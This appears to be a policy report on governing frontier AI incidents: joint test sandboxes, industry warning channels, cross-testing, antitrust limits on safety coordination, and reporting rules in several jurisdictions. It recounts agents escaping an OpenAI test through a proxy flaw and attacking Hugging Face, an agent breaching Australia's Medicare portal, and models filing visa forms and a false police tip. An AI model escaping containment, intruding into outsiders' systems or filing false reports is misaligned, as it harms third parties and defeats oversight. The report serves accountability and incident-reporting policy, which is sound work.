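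The EU's sandbox rules would not automatically have covered these tests. The AI Act largely exempts pre-market testing, unless the developer deliberately tests the system in real-world conditions. It is doubtful that an isolated test becomes a real-world one because the model unexpectedly reaches a real company.

The Irregular cases are a reason to look closely at evaluators that serve several developers. When two clients of the same evaluator have similar incidents, it is worth checking for a common fault, although these cases don't prove that the Meta and Google tests had one. Suppose five developers each use a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 10 percent chance of a serious configuration error. The chance of at least one error is about 41 percent, but all five developers are extremely unlikely to be affected. If they share one evaluator and one set-up, the chance of an error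 falls to 10 percent, but an error affects all five. The expected number of affected developers is 0.5 in both cases.

Once someone discovers the error, a shared evaluator can protect every client with a single repair. It may also be the only party that can compare incidents across developers. But this works only if its confidentiality clauses allow it to warn one client about a problem it found while working for another. Otherwise, the other clients stay exposed to an error their evaluator already knows about.

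### Rules for a joint zone

A joint zone for AI agents therefore needs rules that protect outsiders as well as participants. Before each test, the evaluator should list every system the agent may enter and get written consent from each owner. The regulators can't give this consent on an outsider's behalf, even if they have approved the test. The test plan should state that any system not on the list is off limits, because the people who set up a test and the people who review it may otherwise assume different boundaries.

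The evaluator also has to check that the boundaries hold. A simple check is to place a harmless server outside the test environment and see whether anything inside can reach it. Someone who didn't build the environment should do this before the first run and after every change. If several developers share the environment, one failed check should stop all their tests until the evaluator has repaired the environment.

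Every participating regulator should be able to stop a test on its own. A mistaken stop usually just delays the developer, while stopping a test too late could harm people who never agreed to take the risk. But a government could abuse this power to hold up a foreign competitor of its own companies. To guard against this, a stop could expire after, say, three days unless the lead regulator confirms it. The operator must also be able to cut the agent's connections at once, since a legal order is of little use while the agent is still running.

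If an agent gets out, the evaluator should tell the affected organisation directly within a day or so of discovering this, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. The organisation mainly needs to know when the agent was in its systems and what it touched, so that it can look for damage. The evaluator should then notify the lead regulator and every other developer that uses the same set-up. A deadline that starts at discovery is only useful if someone looks for incidents, so the zone should also require the evaluator to review its records soon after each run. These duties should apply wherever the affected organisation is, including in countries outside the zone.

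The rules on compensation must be clear to outsiders too. The AI Act leaves the developer liable, but a developer might argue that the evaluator caused the damage by misconfiguring the test. An injured company shouldn't have to wait while the developer and evaluator settle the dispute. The zone could require the developer to pay first and recover the money from the evaluator later, with insurance to cover the damage if neither can afford to.

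Participants will want some legal protection in return for accepting these duties. Article 57 of the AI Act protects them from fines only if they follow the sandbox plan. The plan for a joint zone under the Act could include the duty to notify outsiders, so a developer that kept quiet about a breach would lose its protection.

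## How do competing developers share warnings and test each other's models?

Six American developers have had a private channel for warning each other since March 2025. No regulator runs it, and taking part is voluntary. Developers test competitors' models less often. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's in 2025, and in 2026 they came close to a binding agreement to do it again.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange

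The channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta later joined. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year working out what the agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed.

The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". A vulnerability is a weakness in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak that also works on other companies' models. A threat is an attempt to break into or manipulate a model, and a warning about one might describe the group responsible or its methods. A capability of concern is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon. The Forum limits all three to serious risks to national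 security and public safety, so the agreement doesn't cover a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

Companies that receive a warning may use it for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and finding weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a member could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to train its own model to refuse them, but it couldn't use the collection in a sales pitch. This limit is hard to enforce, because training a model to recognise a cyberattack may also teach it something about carrying one out.

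The Forum began with information already public. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them. By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which a scientist and an attacker might both ask.

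Outsiders can check very little of this, because the agreement isn't public. The Forum says the exchange is secure and confidential and complies with antitrust law. It hasn't said how many warnings the members have sent, whether every member has sent one, or how quickly the recipients fixed the problems. Outsiders also can't tell whether a warning goes to all six companies or only some. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. Nothing public shows how many of these incidents the two companies described to the other members.

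It is also unclear how well the agreement covers such incidents. Most of the Forum's examples involve an attacker, which a control incident lacks. An agent that escapes a test environment could count as a weakness in the model or as evidence of "model autonomy", which the Forum lists among the capabilities of concern. But a company that preferred not to share the incident could probably interpret the categories to exclude it.

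The Frontier Model Forum could answer some of these doubts without revealing secrets. Each quarter, it could publish the number of warnings in each category and the typical time to a fix, and have an auditor confirm that each member had contributed. It could also admit more companies. In February it planned a trial with developers outside the Forum, and in May it was still working on expansion. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

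### Warnings about copied models

In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", which often costs much less than building an equally good model from scratch. Developers routinely distil their own models, but the American companies object to what they call adversarial distillation, when others, especially in China, distil their models in breach of the terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was sharing information about adversarial distillation. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

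The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, made the safety case to Congress in June, arguing that distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). A foreign government could then use the copy for cyberattacks on the United States. If whoever made the copy releases it openly, criminals anywhere can use it too.

The companies also have a commercial motive. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the effort as a way to protect their pricing power, since Chinese models are often much cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, American officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs US AI companies billions of dollars in annual profit.

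The sharing probably serves both aims, because blocking a copier protects both the safeguards and the revenue. The channel is confidential, so outsiders cannot see which aim members put first when the two conflict. A company worried mainly about safety would give priority to stopping the copying of dangerous skills, such as finding software flaws, and would warn non-members whose models were also at risk, while one worried mainly about revenue would give priority to stopping its cheapest competitors, whatever they were copying.

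The April reports are weak evidence that members would also share their own failures. A company loses little by warning the others about a Chinese copier, since the copier competes with all of them and the warning needn't reveal any failure by the company.

Working together against a competitor carries a legal risk. Companies can each improve their own defences by telling one another what a copying attempt looks like, but if they agree on which customers to refuse, they may be shutting a competitor out of the market. Meserole told Congress that the industry needed clearer guidance on what it may share under antitrust and export control law, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

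### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company sent its questions through the other's API, the connection that lets outside software use a model, and each relaxed some of its own safeguards so the tests could run.

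Neither company's models did better on every test. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, which avoided many false answers but made the models less useful. o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more mistakes.

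These models are now well out of date, and the comparison had weaknesses even then. Each company had developed its tests while working on its own models, so the tests may have suited those models better. Each also knew more about how to get good answers from its own models, and the scenarios were artificial. Still, the exercise showed that two close competitors could look for faults in each other's products, publish what they found and go on competing.

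OpenAI and Anthropic later tried to formalize such tests. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had been close to an agreement. Their lawyers had worked on a legally binding contract earlier in the year, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data. The contract would not cover unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

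Accounts differ on the status of the cross-testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic. SBS describes past negotiations and cites a source who said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before July. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, and Fladgate both describe the talks as ongoing. Both companies declined to comment.

In July, about 1,200 agents escaped from their test environment during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were running an internal research model, which Anthropic would have had no access to even if the contract had been in force.

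On 15 September, Musk proposed that competing laboratories examine each other's models before release, as a kind of peer review. This would catch some problems before they reached the public. But it would also show each company what its rivals were about to sell, and it might miss models meant only for internal use. No public record shows that the laboratories have taken up the idea.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has instead backed a proposal by Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic, for independent evaluators to work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's. They could examine internal models and the training process without competitors seeing either. Anthropic said it would do this without waiting for the others. However, an evaluator who works alongside a company's staff every day may become less willing to criticise them. A rival has a strong reason to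 look for faults, but also a reason to exaggerate them, so its findings would need checking too.

### Sharing a flaw and delaying a release

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, which means they don't consider whether the agreement did any good. These include price-fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

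Suppose Anthropic discovers a prompt that makes most chatbots explain how to disable a power grid, and sends the prompt to OpenAI with a fix. OpenAI protects its model, and the two companies still compete over price, quality and release dates, so customers get a safer product and lose nothing. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that this statement could be a template for sharing information about vulnerabilities in AI systems.

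Now suppose both companies have new models ready in October and agree to hold them back until January while they study a shared risk. Customers wait three months for a better product. Neither company has to fear losing them to the other in the meantime, so both are under less pressure to improve or to cut prices. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that a court could see such a pact as a limit on output. If the court found the pact to be a "naked" restraint, meaning one that served only to restrict competition, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

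The law treats the two cases differently because each company still decides for itself after a warning, while under the pact they decide together. If OpenAI received Anthropic's warning and chose on its own to delay its model, it would break no law. It would be in legal trouble if it replied that it would wait as long as Anthropic did.

In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. An association of engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public. The precedent is awkward for AI developers because they too justify a joint delay by arguing that competition makes them careless.

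Many kinds of cooperation lie somewhere between a warning and a pact.

| What two competitors do | What it does to competition | Likely legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak and its fix | Each still makes its own decisions | Low |
| Test each other's released models | Little, if they don't discuss plans or prices | Fairly low |
| Describe what an unreleased model can do | May reveal when a product is coming and how good it is | Higher |
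| Agree that a model with a certain capability must pass a safety test before release | May delay products, but could also make them safer | Uncertain |
| Agree to delay their next models | Customers wait, and neither company can overtake the other | High |

The third row is a problem for the Forum because its agreement covers "capabilities of concern". A member can reduce the risk by reporting that models of a certain kind can now find a particular type of software flaw, without giving its own model's release date or scores on other tasks.

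### Amodei's waiver and Ferguson's objection

The law's strictness is a problem if each developer would like to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone. Amodei made this argument in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that developers had begun to use AI to build better AI, and that safety research wasn't keeping up with the faster progress this allowed. He took the Hugging Face attack as proof that existing safeguards were insufficient. He warned that within as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet.

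Amodei therefore wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to development. They might require a model that can hack on its own to pass certain safety tests before further training, or they might cap the computing power used in training. He accepted that some of this would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported.

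FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied within days. He said he was giving his personal opinion, and he didn't name Anthropic. He objected to companies asking for both heavy regulation and permission to coordinate. Asking for heavy regulation, he argued, means asking for "barriers to entry", because a large company can afford to comply and a newcomer may not be able to. Permission to coordinate would then protect the large companies from each other as well. He called this "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint.

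Ferguson's worry is reasonable for the more ambitious parts of Amodei's plan. If the largest developers wrote a common release standard around tests that cost tens of millions of dollars, a smaller company might never release anything. The worry is less convincing as an objection to safety discussions, but those may not need a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said much the same about legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

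The joint slowdown, then, is what needs legal cover, and a waiver for it would be hard to call narrow. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. If the government granted one, it could limit the damage by setting the length of the slowdown itself, letting smaller developers take part in the talks, and publishing the terms.

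On 20 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down AI. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Several chief executives had endorsed Amodei's essay, but an endorsement is not an agreement on what to do, and the consumers will have to prove that the companies made one. The suit may still make company lawyers nervous about harmless conversations, since antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

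The three companies that Lehane mentioned are also planning a joint standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), and is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. A government agency supervises that authority, but the AI companies intend to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch their body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A body that only published good testing methods would cause few antitrust problems. If it told members when they could release a model, it would raise the same antitrust questions as a pact between them, with less protection than a government regulator could offer.

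### Guidance, a bill and an expiring law

Most antitrust experts who have commented prefer guidance to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects anonymous answers from such experts, the most common view was that existing law can handle safety cooperation but that the agencies should explain how. One contributor noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

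The Justice Department already has a suitable procedure, in which a company describes a plan and asks the department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division in September, invited AI developers to discuss their concerns, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. In mid-November the Chamber's experts were still asking for that guidance. The department could use a letter or policy statement to tell companies what it plans to do, and a court might find the document persuasive, but consumers and state governments could still sue.

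Congress can give stronger protection, as it did for cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share with each other signs of a cyberattack or defences against one. It also protects what they tell the government from freedom of information requests, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025).

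But Congress has let the act lapse twice since September 2025, and the latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the act until 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul has held up a long renewal because he wants it to deal with free speech concerns. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the Senate majority leader took the first procedural step on 3 December towards a large package that might include the defence bill, but that negotiators hadn't finished the text.

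If the cyber information-sharing law lapsed, sharing a warning wouldn't become illegal, but lawyers would have fewer legal protections to rely on when approving one. A lapse could also weaken Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearing house, through which companies and government agencies find and repair software flaws. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle depends on the law's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

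Even a full renewal would cover only part of what the Forum's members exchange. A jailbreak that hackers are using probably counts as a sign of a cyberattack. A finding that a model can help design a pathogen almost certainly doesn't, and a report that an agent lied to its testers would be hard to count as one. The main new AI bill in the House, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, concerns what developers owe the public, not what rivals may tell each other. The November version would set a federal minimum for AI rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

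The EU also bans anticompetitive agreements, but the European Commission doesn't have to prove that companies formally agreed on anything. Exchanging information can be enough, as a senior Commission official stressed in March 2026 when discussing software that sets prices (Mayer Brown, *Antitrust At Scale*, 2026). The EU allows cooperation that improves products or technology if consumers get a fair share of the benefit. A shared security fix should meet that test easily, but a joint delay would be much harder to defend.

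The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has been more welcoming than Ferguson. In September she said she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". But an invitation gives them no legal protection, and an American waiver would not apply in Europe. Developers that sell in both markets would need both governments' approval before they could safely agree on a delay.

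## What must be reported, and do the national rules fit together?

Members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to tell each other. A government can order a developer to report, but in 2026 the companies mostly decided whether and when to tell outsiders about an incident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

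The EU, California and China have reporting rules, but none clearly covers an incident in which an AI agent breaks into someone else's computer and does little damage. Most incidents known so far are of this kind. The rules also differ on who must report, how soon and to whom, and none requires an authority to pass a report on to a foreign government.

### The duties side by side

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. A voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines to Article 55. California's law on frontier models is SB 53, and New York's is the RAISE Act. China's nearest equivalent is a set of general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025.

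| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office |
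| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority of the member state where it happened |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, police or another safety authority |
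| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Operators of networks in China | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 4 hours for most operators; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | The provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the supervising department and police |

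Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has a 72-hour deadline. Article 73 will have little effect before December 2027, when the EU's high-risk rules start to apply.

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission has clarified that cybersecurity breaches can count too, but Fischer and Presta point out that this guidance isn't binding. The Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

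California's definition is narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

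If nobody has been hurt, an event counts only if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or involves this kind of deception. Deception doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke it.

The Chinese rules require the operator of the affected network to report an incident. If a foreign AI agent broke into the network of a hospital in Shanghai, the hospital would have to report it within hours, but the rules don't clearly require the agent's developer to report anything. Chinese authorities would learn of the damage quickly but might not learn the cause.

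What happens to a report after it arrives also varies.

| | Confidentiality | Who else may receive it | Penalty for not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Other EU authorities; foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with the EU or a member state | Article 55: up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 73: set by member states |
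| California | Exempt from the state's public records law | The governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government; the public gets an anonymised annual summary | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| China | Officials must keep business secrets and personal data confidential | National authorities, within an hour for major incidents | Heavier if an operator reports late or falsely and serious harm results; lighter or none if it took reasonable precautions and reported on time |

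In New York, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These rules send reports to authorities within the same country or the EU, but rarely beyond. The AI Act does allow confidential reports to be shared with regulators outside the EU under a suitable arrangement. California's list of recipients includes the US federal government but no foreign governments, so Australia, for example, would depend on the federal government to pass on a Californian report.

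A developer with $30 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of up to $900 million in the EU and $1 million in California for failing to report the same event. China gives operators who report promptly a partial safe harbour, which the European and Californian reporting duties don't include.

No American federal law fills the gaps. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and that every state requires notice when certain personal data leaks. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked, no investor or consumer was harmed and no rule for its industry applies. Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October, would come under the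 four-day rule once listed, but an incident that harms other people may still seem immaterial to shareholders.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications its model had filed, one in May and 19 in August. The next day, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models and repair the damage. It called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

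The demand seems to have little legal force of its own. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), President Trump created the task force to coordinate federal policy and report to him within 120 days. Neither job gives it the power to fine anyone. In a television interview on 17 October, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, used the visa forms to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). That undercuts the claim that a duty already existed, because the task force would have less to consider if reporting were already mandatory.

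Companies still have reasons to comply. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sits on his task force. As Merken and Scarcella note, the FTC can pursue a company for deceiving consumers if the company hides known weaknesses or makes false claims about its safeguards. Such an action would rest on consumer protection law, though, and would not make the task force's statement a general duty to report.

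At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force agreed to develop ways for laboratories to give "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the defence official designing the process, described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November. The task force's recommendations are due in early February 2027.

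The federal guidance of 16 October is more practical, but developers are not legally required to follow it. In it, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advise developers to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting the system. They define a control near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. As Hoefer points out, records like these would also help insurers judge which controls reduce risk and help courts tell a foreseeable failure from a new one.

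In November the task force turned to liability, but accounts of its recommendations differ. According to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, an unnamed official told Bloomberg that the task force had urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next twelve months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones. But Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the relief is for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* likewise describes options for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to come forward without fear of legal consequences.

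The second version seems more likely, because it appears both in the official account of the meeting and in the wording that Geller quotes. In the Hugging Face case, it would protect Hugging Face, which suffered the attack, but not OpenAI, whose agents carried it out. It would encourage victims to report, as the Chinese rules do, but would not reduce the developer's reasons for staying silent.

Both versions of the recommendation ask agencies to use their discretion. Neither binds state governments or stops private lawsuits. Criminal law is a smaller worry for developers because the main American hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions. But Clayton has told developers that if their product hacks a website, "you are responsible".

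### What Australia has agreed to consider

The Medicare breach led to an urgent Australian review, and in November 2026 the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, reports that one recommendation was to consider a duty to notify the authorities within a set time. The duty might cover both misbehaving models and cyber incidents caused by agents. Accepting the recommendation committed the government only to considering such a duty and did not change Australian law.

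The government will also consider requiring developers to manage serious risks, allow independent assessments, publish their safety frameworks and maintain controls throughout a model's development. Officials will look at a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that took no reasonable steps to stop its model from doing damage. Albanese said Australia would have a new AI safety regulator and that work on the recommendations had begun.

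A duty covering every stage of development would be valuable because the Medicare agent was an internal system. Australia would have trouble inspecting a laboratory in California to enforce that duty, but it has some leverage over a company that wants to keep selling in Australia. A developer that ignored the law would risk more than a fine.

### Three incidents, tested against the rules

The attack on Hugging Face is the best test of the existing laws, because authorities on both sides of the Atlantic had to decide whether those laws applied. It came from an OpenAI evaluation that began on 9 July. An agent used a previously unknown flaw in a package-cache proxy, a server that passes software into the test environment, to reach the open internet. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face announced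 the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack didn't meet their reporting threshold. This is a natural reading of SB 53. OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion. The deception category is the most arguable of the four, but an official would still have to find that the agents had deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe materially more likely.

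OpenAI notified the EU, but it is less clear whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably fell outside the definition of a reportable incident, since it caused no death, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official argued that this exemption ends when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Legal experts quoted in the press disagree, and a company fined on this theory would probably challenge the fine in court.

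If the Commission is right that the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day deadline passed on 25 July. The AI Office could not yet impose fines, because its enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office later judged the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked both for more. The office has found no breach of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests come before formal proceedings, that a developer can be fined for a misleading answer, and that the office can then evaluate the model itself.

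In the Medicare case, the agent gained access on 19 June, OpenAI learned of it in August and the Australian government received the email on 10 September. The agent also reached three other systems. Albanese described the effect on privacy as minor, and there were no signs that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. Because the incident caused no serious harm and had no obvious effect on the EU market, neither the Californian nor the European reporting duty would have applied.

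Even a duty that did apply would have removed only part of the delay, because every deadline in the table runs from some form of discovery or awareness. Fischer and Presta say OpenAI waited a month, which puts its discovery of the break-in around 10 August. By then, about 52 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email had passed. A 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell Canberra by about 13 August, and a 15-day deadline by about 25 August.

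The same thing happened in Philadelphia, where an Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so nearly all of the delay came before detection. The same may be true of the visa forms, since the first application was submitted about five months before the State Department heard of it.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Visa forms |
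|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 and the code | Disputed; if covered, due by 25 July | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Threshold not met, according to officials | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| New York and Illinois, had their laws been in force | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| China's rules | Not covered; no network in China was involved | Not covered | Not covered |
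| US guidance, had it existed | Covered, but voluntary | Covered, but voluntary | Covered, but voluntary |
| Australia's possible duty | Depends on whether foreign victims count | Probably covered | Depends on whether foreign victims count |

Shorter deadlines alone would therefore change very little. New York will give developers a fifth of the time California does, but with essentially the same narrow definition of what they must report, and no breakout so far has clearly met it. The American guidance has a better and broader definition, based on whether an agent significantly exceeded its limits rather than how much damage followed. But the guidance has no legal force, so developers have a duty to report only under the narrowest definitions.

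### Could one report serve several authorities?

A developer whose AI agent operates across borders may have to report the same incident to several governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has published a common format for these reports. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including when it happened, the harm and who suffered it, the economic sector, and the data, model and task involved. Countries can use the same criteria while deciding for themselves how to respond.

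If OpenAI had used this format in August to describe the Medicare breach, the same description of the agent, its task, the portal and the apparent harm could have gone to the Australian government, the EU's AI Office and California's emergency office. With a shared reference number, all three would have known they were looking at the same incident. They could also have compared it with the Hugging Face attack without first checking whether the reports defined "harm" and "model" the same way.

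The authorities would still need different information from OpenAI. California would ask whether anyone had been hurt or whether the agent had deceived its developer. The AI Office would ask about effects on the EU market and the type of serious incident, which determines the deadline. In Australia, the agency running the portal would first have needed the exact times of access, the network addresses the agent used and the files it opened, so that it could search its logs. The OECD designed its framework to help policymakers understand incidents and assess risks, so even a complete form may not help an engineer find an intruder.

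A developer can't fully explain an incident's cause within 72 hours, and an early guess may turn out to be wrong. The authorities could accept a few fields at first, such as what happened, when, and whether it is still going on, and let the developer add the rest later. The developer would file this first version by the strictest deadline, so authorities with later deadlines would receive it early.

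Confidentiality rules are harder to standardise than the reporting form. California exempts these reports from its public records law, but the exemption protects only the copy held in California. If another recipient has to release its copy on request, the developer will leave sensitive details out of the whole report, even though other recipients could have kept them confidential. A shared core report with separate confidential annexes would avoid this. Every recipient could get the core, while the details of how the agent got past a safeguard would go only to authorities that can protect them.

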